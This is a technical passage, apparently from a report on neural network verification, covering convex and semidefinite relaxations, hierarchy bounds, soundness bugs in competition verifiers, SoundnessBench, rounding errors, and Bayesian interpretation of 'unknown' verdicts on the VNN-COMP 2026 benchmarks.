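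That comparison overstates the practical advantage for some queries. To prove only that the maximum is at most 1.2, a single-neuron verifier can split first on the last comparison in the network. In one half, the output is the tenth input, which is at most 1, so that half needs no more splitting. The other half is the same problem with nine inputs. This order needs ten pieces, whereas starting from the first comparison needs all 512.

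Added neurons can also restore exactness. If *a* and *b* are the true lowest and highest outputs of the network, the extra layers

*c*(*y*) = *a* + ReLU(*y* − *a*) − ReLU(*y* − *b*)

leave every real output unchanged and clip anything outside the range. The whole-layer relaxation of the extended network is then exact. But the construction requires *a* and *b*, which are what the verifier was supposed to find. Its value is theoretical, because it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that a whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly.

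No such result holds for the triangle relaxation. Baader and colleagues proved that it is inexact for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. But every function of one input that only rises or only falls can be computed by a network for which intervals are exact. The triangle relaxation extends this to every convex function of one input, and multi-neuron relaxations extend it to every piecewise linear one.

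These results concern exact bounds, which safety queries rarely need. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function and any error above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function so that even interval bounds are accurate to within that error. So when a property has a positive worst-case margin but simple relaxations can't verify it, the cause is the particular network that training produced, not the function itself. Using a network that is easier to verify would require either deploying it or proving that it agrees closely enough with the original.

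### Products of neurons

A ReLU with input *z* and output *y* satisfies *y* ≥ 0, *y* − *z* ≥ 0, and *y*(*y* − *z*) = 0. The last condition forces the output to be either 0 or *z*, but it contains a product of variables, which a linear program cannot express. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a separate variable for every product of two quantities, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix of the actual products.

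On the two-input maximum, this gives an upper bound of (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. Against the limit of 1.2, the proved margin is −0.007, so the verdict is still "unknown". The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires the product of two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. This lowers the bound to about 1.073, which proves the property.

Brown and colleagues showed how to make this kind of formulation exact by requiring the matrix to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of product tables, each built from a vector with no negative entries. The resulting problem is convex and has the same minimum as the original query, but even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. All the difficulty of verification is in that condition, and the rest of the formulation is linear.

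When a solver uses a weaker condition than complete positivity, the gap arises because the solver enforces constraints only on the sum of the tables. One table can violate an inequality if another compensates, and then the sum describes no mixture of real runs of the network. Parrilo's hierarchy of conditions, which Brown and colleagues use, approaches complete positivity step by step, and the doubly non-negative relaxation is its lowest level.

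Even this lowest level can be very tight on small networks. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested it in *(DNN)^2* on 100 networks per architecture, each with two inputs and random weights, and compared its bounds with an exact solver's. The doubly non-negative bound was exact in all but two cases, while the ordinary semidefinite bound became looser as the networks grew. Whether this result holds for larger, trained networks is an open question. The computation required makes this hard to test. In a separate timing test, the direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units each.

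To reduce computation, Zhang and colleagues search over a much thinner matrix whose product with its transpose gives the large one. This search can stop at a local minimum, which is not a valid lower bound if it lies above the relaxation's true minimum. They therefore add a second computation to certify when the search has found the global minimum. It confirmed 84 to 100 percent of the results, depending on the architecture. A safety case cannot use the unconfirmed results as proved bounds, even if they happen to be correct.

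The theorem of Mao and colleagues does not apply to these relaxations, because they use a single matrix to link quantities from all layers. A simpler network from the theorem's proof has one input *s* between −1 and 1 and computes 2|*s*| + 2|ReLU(*s*) − 0.5|, which has a true minimum of 1. With the layers arranged as in the proof, every layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 or less, and the ordinary semidefinite relaxation also gives 0. The doubly non-negative relaxation gives at least 0.5, so it can prove that the output is at least 0.5, which no layer-by-layer relaxation can.

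### Hierarchies that reach the exact answer

A relaxation hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly tight programs. The Sherali-Adams hierarchy starts by giving each unstable ReLU a variable δ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation. Level *k* multiplies every constraint by products of *k* factors, each δ or 1 − δ for a different unit, and simplifies using δ² = δ.

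The two-input maximum has one unstable unit, so level 1 is the last level. The starting constraints include *y* ≤ δ and *y* ≤ *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1 − δ, where *y* is the ReLU's output.

- Multiplying the second constraint by δ gives δ*y* ≤ δ(*x*₁ − *x*₂), since δ(1 − δ) = 0.
- Multiplying the first by 1 − δ gives (1 − δ)*y* ≤ 0.
- Adding these inequalities and then *x*₂ gives *x*₂ + *y* ≤ δ*x*₁ + (1 − δ)*x*₂.
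- Multiplying *x*₁ ≤ 1 by δ and *x*₂ ≤ 1 by 1 − δ shows that the right-hand side is at most δ + (1 − δ) = 1.

This performs the split from the previous section inside one linear program. With *m* unstable units, level *m* contains a case for every combination of on and off states, so it is always exact. There are 1,024 combinations for 10 units and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. In the worst case, branch and bound has to check just as many, but it can skip a whole group of combinations once a bound settles that group.

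The Lasserre hierarchy, named after Jean-Bernard Lasserre, extends the semidefinite approach from products of two quantities to longer products. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) applies it to the question of how fast a network's output can change. Its matrix at level *d*, the moment matrix, has one row for every product of at most *d* variables, including the empty product. With *n* variables that makes (*n* + *d*)!/(*n*! *d*!) rows:

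| Level | Rows with 100 variables | Memory for one full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 82 kilobytes |
| 2 | 5,151 | 212 megabytes |
| 3 | 176,851 | 250 gigabytes |

The memory figures assume eight bytes per entry. Solvers need several such matrices, and the time per step grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows, so a step at level 3 takes about 40,000 times as long as one at level 2.

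Convergence in this hierarchy means that the bound approaches the true value as the level rises without limit. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) states the general conditions for convergence, mainly that the region is bounded. The general theorem does not give a level that is high enough for a given query. The paper proves that level 2 suffices, under some further conditions, for networks with one hidden layer in which each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other. This result does not cover typical networks, because every unit in an ordinary fully connected layer shares its inputs with all the others.

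*A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) describes relaxations between level 1 and level 2. They apply the stronger conditions only to selected subsets of variables, with the size and number of subsets chosen to fit the available memory. On robustness problems where level 2 was intractable, they gave better bounds than level 1.

### When a semidefinite bound is exact

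A semidefinite solver returns a matrix along with the bound, and sometimes the matrix shows that the bound is exact. At level 1, the bound is exact if the matrix has rank one, meaning that its entries are the pairwise products of the entries of a single vector. That vector satisfies all the ReLU conditions, so it describes a real run of the network, and the network's output on that run's input equals the bound.

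At higher levels, the corresponding test, called the flatness condition, compares the rank of the moment matrix with that of one of its smaller blocks, which contains only shorter products. If the ranks are equal, the relaxation is exact. *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this test and notes that the hierarchy becomes exact at a low level in many practical problems. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version of the test and describes how to extract the inputs that attain the minimum.

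The test matters most when the proved bound is negative. If the matrix passes, the true worst margin is also negative and the extracted input is a counterexample, so the verdict is "falsified". Because solvers work with rounded numbers, the test needs a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, but running the network once on the extracted input shows whether it is a real counterexample.

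When a matrix fails the level-1 test, the bound may be either loose or exact. On the two-input maximum, the solution that gives the semidefinite bound of 1.207 has rank two, and the bound is loose. But the real network reaches its maximum at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average of the product tables for those two points also has rank two. A solver that found the exact bound could return this average, which would also fail the test.

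### Limits on every efficient method

Solving a fixed level of any of these semidefinite hierarchies to a given accuracy takes polynomial time. Complexity theory therefore limits what that level can guarantee, including in cases that the theorem of Mao and colleagues does not cover. Unlike that theorem, the limits below depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on how closely a proved safe distance can approach the true one, which is the smallest change to an input that alters its classification. When distance is measured by adding up the changes to all the input's components, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor better than about ln *n* for every network with *n* neurons, which is roughly 9 for 10,000 neurons. The proof encodes set cover, the problem of covering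 a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Typical results can be much better. On small networks, with distance measured by the largest change to any single component, the paper's own fast methods came within a factor of two or three of the exact answer.

The highest output is even harder to estimate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating it within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Even an estimate within a factor of a million would show whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already hard to determine.

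A relaxation gap is a difference, so results about additive error are more relevant here. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that approximating the lowest output to within a certain constant is NP-hard, even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. These networks are deep and encode all the true-or-false values of a logic puzzle in the digits of one number. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a similar result, for any error below 0.25, for a network of the same width that feeds its output back into itself. Having few inputs or narrow layers therefore does not guarantee a small gap.

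*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification remains hard when random noise is added to the weights, so its difficulty does not depend on choosing them precisely. However, all of these results are worst-case, and none of them predicts the gap on a particular trained network.

### What a failure at a given level means

When a relaxation at some level fails to prove a property and no counterexample is known, the failure is a fact about that relaxation with those settings. As with the triangle relaxation, the proved bound still limits how large a violation could be but does not show whether one exists.

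Because the verifier is sound, each additional level removes only true properties from the unknown queries, so the share of false properties among those that remain can only rise. This is a reason to infer more from a query that remains unknown after several levels than from one that remains unknown after the first.

As stronger relaxations prove more queries, the share of the remaining unknown queries that are false rises, but it rises less if the levels tend to fail on the same queries. For example, suppose that 90 of 100 queries are true, 10 are false, and no attack finds a counterexample. If the first level proves 80 percent of the true queries, 18 of them remain unknown, so 36 percent of the unknown queries are false. If the second and third levels each prove 80 percent of the true queries still open, fewer than one remains on average, and the false share rises to 93 percent. If they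 each prove only 10 percent, about 15 remain, and the share rises to only 41 percent. Such small gains are plausible when the levels come from the same sequence of relaxations, because when one level fails on a network, the next often fails for the same reason.

The padded network of Mao and colleagues is the extreme case. Its true minimum output is 1, but windows of 1 to 54 layers all give a lower bound of 0. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" all 54 times for both "the output is at least 0.5", which is true, and "the output is at least 1.5", which is false. Counting failures cannot distinguish the true claim from the false one. The unchanging bound could also easily look like convergence to the true minimum.

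Even when a verdict that stays "unknown" under a stronger relaxation makes a violation more likely, the stronger relaxation may also reduce the largest violation that remains possible. For the two-input maximum with a limit of 1.2, moving from the triangle to the semidefinite relaxation reduces it from 0.3 to 0.007. A violation that small may be tolerable, even though the verdict is still "unknown".

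## Checking that "verified" and "falsified" can be trusted

A proved bound can be trusted only if the program that computed it is sound. A tool that wrongly answers "verified" also returns fewer "unknown" results than a sound one, so choosing the tool with the fewest unknowns may mean choosing a faulty one. The "verified" and "falsified" answers therefore need checking before the "unknown" ones are weighed.

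Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, on the sentence classifiers of safeNLP, SobolBox left only 49 of 1,080 queries unanswered, while PyRAT, a verifier that computes proved bounds, left 102. But SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and answers "verified" if that range contains no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received credit for 795 "verified" answers, although α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. At least 362 of the credited answers therefore contradict a counterexample.

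### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

On hard queries, usually nobody knows the right answer. If one tool proves a property and no other tool finds a counterexample, either the proof is right or the attacks are too weak. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by training networks with counterexamples that they knew about and standard attacks could not find. They built each network in four steps:

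1. They generated 20 random points, gave each a random label from two classes, and drew a box around each point. The points have 10, 25 or 75 components, and the boxes do not overlap.
2. For ten of the points, they chose a counterexample by moving every component up or down by at least 98 percent of the distance the box allows. The chosen input therefore lies near a corner of the box.
3. They trained the network to misclassify the chosen inputs and, at the same time, to resist attacks everywhere else in the boxes.
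4. They attacked each box from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, and also with AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that all of these missed.

The two training goals conflict, but two techniques reconcile them. The training stops increasing the wrong class's lead on a counterexample once it reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find. In tests on one architecture, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden with this limit, compared with at most 1.2 without it. The training also reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds, since learning to resist a new attack can undo the resistance to earlier ones. When Zhou and colleagues used only the latest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden.

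Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived the final attacks, and nearly all of the 26 networks contain at least one of these. A tool that returns "verified" for any of the 206 corresponding queries has a bug. Each network also has ten points without a planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

Zhou and colleagues found wrong proofs in three well-established verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on activations, "verified" all ten false queries on two networks with average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which returned wrong bounds without warning whenever the window moved by a distance other than its own width. The library's developers have since fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, "verified"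 29 of 30 false queries on two vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but have not found the cause.

No tool made an error on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling. Bugs of this kind are specific to particular operations, so finding no errors on one architecture is little evidence that a tool is correct on another.

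The benchmark can also miss smaller errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the bounds on intermediate values. Neither tool gave a false "verified" until the shrinkage reached 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network. In another test, they made the tools skip some of the subproblems created by branch and bound, and the benchmark revealed this only when the tools skipped at least 38 percent.

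### Contradictory answers that both scored

The competition adopted a benchmark based on this work. In 2025, α,β-CROWN falsified all 50 of the benchmark's queries, while NeuralSAT answered "verified" on 12 of them and CORA on 18. The official results show no penalty for either tool. The organisers also published results under a different rule for accepting counterexamples, and in those results all 30 "verified" answers count as wrong.

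Under the official rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers replayed it. The alternative rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth, so the counterexamples that changed the outcome must have missed the exact requirement by less than that. α,β-CROWN also received full points for its 50 answers under the official rule, so tools on both sides of each disagreement received points.

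| Benchmark | Tool | "Verified" answers credited under the exact rule | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNV | 190 | 0 | 19 |
| safeNLP | SobolBox | 795 | 21 | 403 |

CIFAR-100 contains 200 queries about image classifiers. NNV came first on it under the exact rule and last under the tolerant one. NNV "verified" 190 of the queries and α,β-CROWN falsified 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19.

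NNV's developers describe several sound methods and one based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives "only probabilistic guarantees". They don't say which method produced the CIFAR-100 answers. A probabilistic guarantee can be correct even if a counterexample exists, because it allows for violations in a small part of the region. A safety case can use such a guarantee but must state it as a probability, not as a proof.

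### What the 2026 error counts include

In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN. These figures combine "falsified" answers whose counterexample was missing or invalid with wrong proofs, the only one of the two errors that makes a network look safer than it is.

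Agate's total is high because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. It had 86 on safeNLP, where two other tools settled every query and found 418 true properties and 662 false ones. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 and correctly falsified 573, so at most 28 of its errors were on true properties and at least 58 were on false ones. The totals do not show whether NeuralSAT "proved" those false properties or found counterexamples that failed on replay. Anyone relying on the tool would have to check the individual answers to find out.

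### A claim that nobody could refute

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "verified" on all 200 queries of the 2026 vision-transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN was next with 123, followed by Vibecheck with 111. No tool falsified any query, so ACT received full points.

Under the competition's rules, a tool that reports a property as false must supply a valid counterexample; otherwise, a "verified" answer stands. Tools are especially unlikely to find counterexamples on this benchmark because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded. The team warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

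There is reason to doubt ACT's results. In 2023, Marabou also "verified" every query on a vision-transformer benchmark from the same team, and the organisers later found that its results were unsound. ACT also proved far fewer queries than α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers (35 against 127). But removing the images with known counterexamples makes the remaining properties more likely to be true, and a tool can suit one architecture better than another. The published results are not enough to tell whether ACT is right.

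Without ACT's proofs, a safety case could have as many as 77 unresolved queries instead of none. Until someone checks those proofs, the cautious course is to rely only on the queries that another tool also proved and treat the rest as unresolved.

### When guessing pays

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that is right with probability *p* averages 10*p* − 150(1 − *p*) points per answer. This is more than the zero points for "unknown" when *p* is above 93.75 percent.

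That calculation assumes that the organisers detect every error. If they detect a wrong "verified" answer only with probability *d* and otherwise reward it, the average becomes

10*p* + (1 − *p*)[10(1 − *d*) − 150*d*] = 10 − 160*d*(1 − *p*).

Guessing now raises the expected score when *p* is above 1 − 1/(16*d*). If the organisers detect half of all errors, the threshold falls to 87.5 percent, and if they detect a tenth, it falls to 37.5 percent. Below a detection rate of one in 16, guessing always raises the expected score. Detection made a large difference to SobolBox's score on safeNLP in 2025, where the same answers received 6,950 points when the organisers counted 21 errors and −54,170 when they counted 403.

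The scoring further weakens the penalty by counting a negative total on a benchmark as zero. A tool that cannot settle any query on a benchmark therefore loses no points by answering "verified" on all of them.

If a developer runs only one verifier for a safety case, a wrong "verified" answer may be even less likely to be caught than in the competition, because no competing tool is looking for counterexamples. It therefore makes sense to reverse the competition's burden of proof and ask for supporting evidence with every "verified" answer.

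### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof can fail to describe the deployed network. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. Take the network

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, the network returns *x* for every input between 0 and 1. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so *x* + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000 and the network returns 0. The property "the output is at least 0.5 when *x* is between 0.6 and 1" is provable in exact arithmetic, yet the deployed network violates it on every input in that range.

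Trained networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit smaller errors too. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs to a trained network that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

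PyRAT's developers say that it does this on a CPU, but they don't claim the same for the GPU, which it can use for large networks. If a verifier ignores rounding in the network, an analyst can compensate by requiring a larger proved margin. For example, if rounding can change the margin by at most 0.0001, a soundly computed bound of at least 0.0001 also covers the deployed network. The analyst has to establish that limit for each network, since the error in the earlier example is as large as 1.

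Rounding also affects counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For 2026, the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly inside the region and replayed it with fixed software versions:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the tool scores and the counterexample refutes any "verified" answer from another tool.
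- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still scores, but the organisers do not penalise tools that answered "verified".

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the replay itself involves rounding. Contradictory answers to the same query can still both score. A safety case should treat such a query as a near failure whichever answer is right. Even if the proof is valid, its bound cannot exceed the true margin at the disputed input, so there is almost no room for error.

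### When a counterexample is not a hazard

A counterexample that still violates the property when replayed may nonetheless show acceptable behaviour, as the violations of ACAS Xu property φ2 did. Reviewers must also check whether the input can occur, because verifiers work with simple regions that often contain impossible inputs.

MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, concerns image classifiers for indoor robots whose camera moves slightly along or around one axis. The movement has one degree of freedom, but each query gives each of 5,376 pixel values its own range, from the lowest to the highest value it takes during the movement. Each query therefore covers images that combine pixel values from different camera positions, which the camera would never record. α,β-CROWN falsified 6 of the 100 queries, but these verdicts alone do not show whether any real camera position causes an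 error.

The safeNLP queries have a similar problem. Their inputs are vectors of 30 numbers that represent sentences, and each region is the smallest box containing the vectors for several rewordings of one sentence. A counterexample is a point in that box, but it may not correspond to any sentence.

Including impossible inputs does no harm when the answer is "verified", because the proof covers the real inputs too. When the answer is "falsified", a reviewer has to connect the counterexample to something that could happen. For MetaRoom, the reviewer could search the camera's range of movement for a real image that the network misclassifies. For safeNLP, the reviewer would have to find a real sentence that the classifier gets wrong.

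If the reviewer decides that a counterexample is harmless, the query does not become "verified", because the same region may contain other counterexamples that are dangerous. The analyst has to exclude the harmless behaviour by narrowing the region or rewriting the property, then run the verifier again.

### Checks to ask for

For each "falsified" answer, the developer should provide the counterexample input and replay it on the software and hardware that the deployed system will use. The developer should also record the resulting margin, so that readers can tell a clear violation from a borderline one.

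For a "verified" answer, the strongest evidence is a proof that a separate program can check. The proof lists the pieces the verifier split the query into and gives a short calculation for each. For the earlier two-input network and the limit of 1.2, the proof has one piece for each side of the split. Where *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, a violation would need *x*₁ > 1.2, which contradicts *x*₁ ≤ 1. The calculation for the other piece is the same, with *x*₂ in place of *x*₁. The checker confirms that the pieces cover the whole square and repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions, so it would catch both a missing piece and a wrong bound. It can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not need to search.

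These proofs are not yet standard. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with specific verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof also doesn't show that the verifier checked the intended property. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar.

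Where no checkable proof is available, developers can test a verifier by planting counterexamples in networks that use the same operations as the deployed one. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark is another test with known answers, built from 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic puzzles. But its counterexamples are not hidden, and eight of the 13 tools in 2026 found all 50. A tool that finds a counterexample with its attack may never run its proof code on that false property, so this benchmark tests the proof code less well than SoundnessBench does.

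ACT includes another check that takes less computation and also works on the deployed network. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values inside it with the bounds the verifier computed. If a value falls outside its bounds by more than rounding can explain, the bounds are wrong, even if the final verdict is right. The check can miss errors that affect only inputs outside the sample.

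A second verifier helps most if it shares little code with the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on the false pooling queries because they used the same library, which SuperSimple also uses. The second verifier must also be able to settle the query. PyRAT did not repeat the pooling error, but it proved and falsified nothing on those networks, so comparing its answers with the others would not have exposed the bug.

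## How much an unknown verdict should change the estimate of danger

If a developer has checked a verifier's "verified" and "falsified" answers and trusts them, how much an "unknown" verdict should change the estimate of danger depends on two rates. The *proof rate* is the share of safe queries (those whose property is true) that the tool proves. The *attack success rate* is the share of unsafe queries (those whose property is false) for which it finds a counterexample.

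Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are unsafe, and a tool proves 80 percent of the safe ones and finds counterexamples for 60 percent of the unsafe ones. It leaves 180 safe and 40 unsafe queries unanswered, so an unknown verdict raises the estimated chance that a query is unsafe from 10 percent to 18 percent. If the two rates are swapped, the tool leaves 360 safe and 20 unsafe queries unanswered, and an unknown verdict lowers the estimate to 5 percent.

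### The likelihood ratio

Write *p* for the proof rate and *a* for the attack success rate. A sound tool never proves an unsafe query, so it leaves a fraction 1 − *a* of the unsafe queries unanswered. No valid counterexample exists for a safe query, so it leaves a fraction 1 − *p* of the safe ones. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then gives

odds of unsafe to safe after "unknown" = prior odds × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*).

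The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. It exceeds 1 only when *p* is greater than *a*, so an unknown verdict makes a query more likely to be unsafe only if the tool proves safe queries more reliably than it finds counterexamples to unsafe ones. In the first example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2, which gives odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18 percent.

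When a tool that only searches for attacks finds nothing, the odds of danger are multiplied by 1 − *a*, which can only lower them. If the tool only computes bounds, a failed proof multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *p*), which can only raise them. Most verifiers do both, so an unknown verdict lowers the odds if *a* is greater than *p* and raises them if it is smaller.

Converting the likelihood ratio into a probability of danger requires a prior. A ratio of 4 raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 250, and a prior of 50 percent to 80 percent. The most direct source for the prior is a random sample of queries that a stronger tool has settled. Without one, an analyst may have to use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of prior beliefs.

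### ACAS Xu, step by step

The 2026 competition provides data for this calculation, because stronger tools settled most of what the baseline SuperSimple left unanswered. On ACAS Xu, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples apiece. SuperSimple proved 54 properties and falsified 38. If the stronger tools are right, the update runs as follows:

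1. The prior odds are 47/139 = 0.338, which corresponds to a base rate of 25 percent.
2. The attack success rate is 38/47, or 81 percent, so SuperSimple missed 19 percent of the unsafe queries.
3. The proof rate is 54/139, or 39 percent, so it left 61 percent of the safe queries unproved.
4. The likelihood ratio is (9/47)/(85/139) = 0.313.
5. The new odds are 0.338 × 0.313 = 0.106, which is a probability of 9.6 percent.

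Subtraction gives the same answer, since 9 of the 94 unanswered queries are unsafe. The formula becomes useful when an analyst measures the two rates on queries that a stronger tool can settle, then applies them to queries that the stronger tool has not been run on.

The result is imprecise because the sample has only 47 unsafe queries. Nine misses out of 47 are compatible with a long-run miss rate of roughly 10 to 33 percent, which would put the result anywhere between 5 and 15 percent. This range also assumes that the queries are independent, which is not true of the ACAS Xu queries.

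### Fifteen benchmarks

The same subtraction works on every benchmark where SuperSimple settled at least one query. The table leaves out SAT ReLU, where SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers, because the formula assumes that the tool's answers are right.

| Benchmark | Unsafe queries broken | Safe queries proved | Left unanswered | Later proved safe | Later falsified | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
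| safeNLP (sentences) | 662 of 662 | 161 of 418 | 257 | 257 | 0 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | none known | 26 of 194 | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 33 of 33 | 0 of 129 | 167 | 129 | 0 | 38 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 35 of 39 | 0 of 139 | 165 | 139 | 4 | 22 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 38 of 47 | 54 of 139 | 94 | 85 | 9 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter (rewritten networks) | 24 of 24 | 28 of 96 | 68 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
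| YOLO (object detection) | none known | 8 of 66 | 64 | 58 | 0 | 6 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 0 of 6 | 17 of 62 | 52 | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Certified training (photographs) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 27 | 49 | 27 | 1 | 21 |
| SoundnessBench (artificial) | 0 of 45 | 11 of 14 | 49 | 3 | 45 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 1 of 1 | 14 of 59 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA (small images) | 126 of 127 | 21 of 25 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 28 |
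| Distribution shift (digits) | 8 of 8 | 53 of 64 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 29 of 29 | 120 of 121 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In most rows, the later verdicts come from the tool that did best on that benchmark. The CIFAR-100 and certified training rows also include verdicts on queries that only another tool settled, so CIFAR-100 has 38 open queries, although α,β-CROWN alone left 40. Some of the other open counts may be slightly too high because they leave out such verdicts.

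The assumption that the stronger tools are right matters more for proofs than for counterexamples, because the organisers replayed the counterexamples. If a proof were wrong, an unsafe query would be counted as safe, and the baseline's unknown verdicts would look more harmless than they are. Some proofs rest on one tool. On NN4Sys, for example, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties and the runner-up proved only 184.

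The published results also don't separate timeouts and errors from runs that finished with a negative bound. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, so many of the missing answers on large networks may be timeouts. The rates therefore depend on the machine and time limit as well as the tool.

Across all 15 benchmarks, SuperSimple left 1,229 queries unanswered. Other tools have proved 1,046 of them and falsified 66, so 6 percent of those now settled are unsafe, compared with 40 percent of all settled queries. Unknown verdicts therefore look reassuring overall, but the 6 percent figure depends on which benchmarks the competing teams voted into the main track and how many queries each contains. Without SoundnessBench, it would be 2 percent.

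### Why the same verdict points in opposite directions

The people who proposed the benchmarks chose many of the queries by first running a verifier or an attack. This selection directly affects *p* and *a*.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every query that plain CROWN could prove, to make it harder, but keeps some queries with known counterexamples. SuperSimple relies on CROWN and its optimised version, and it proved none of the remaining properties. With *p* at zero, the likelihood ratio is 1 − *a*. This can never exceed 1, so an unknown verdict on this benchmark can lower the estimate of danger but never raise it.

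The ml4acopf benchmark uses neural networks that predict how to run a power grid. Each query tests whether the predictions stay close to satisfying the physical and engineering limits. The perturbation sizes and permitted violations were adjusted until a simple gradient attack found no counterexamples. SuperSimple's attack found none either, although stronger tools falsified six queries. The share of unsafe queries that SuperSimple falsifies, *a*, is therefore zero. If *p* is the share of safe queries it proves, an unknown verdict is 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely for an unsafe query as for a safe one. Here that ratio is 1.38, so an unknown verdict raises the estimated unsafe share from 9 to 12 percent.

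The vision-transformer benchmark applies both filters, excluding most queries that a strong attack could break and those that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. Both rates are then close to zero for a tool like SuperSimple, so the ratio is close to 1 and an unknown verdict should barely change the estimate of danger.

SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. On this benchmark, *a* is again zero but *p* is 79 percent, which gives a ratio of 4.7. Among the settled queries, the unsafe share rises from 76 percent overall to 94 percent for those with an unknown verdict.

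Selection affects the base rate too. Cersyve contains networks meant to certify that a control system stays safe, some before and some after a final round of training, and 6 of its 12 properties are false. CIFAR-100's proposers deliberately kept about 18 percent of queries with known counterexamples so that the benchmark could expose unsound tools. Neither figure measures how often such networks fail in practice.

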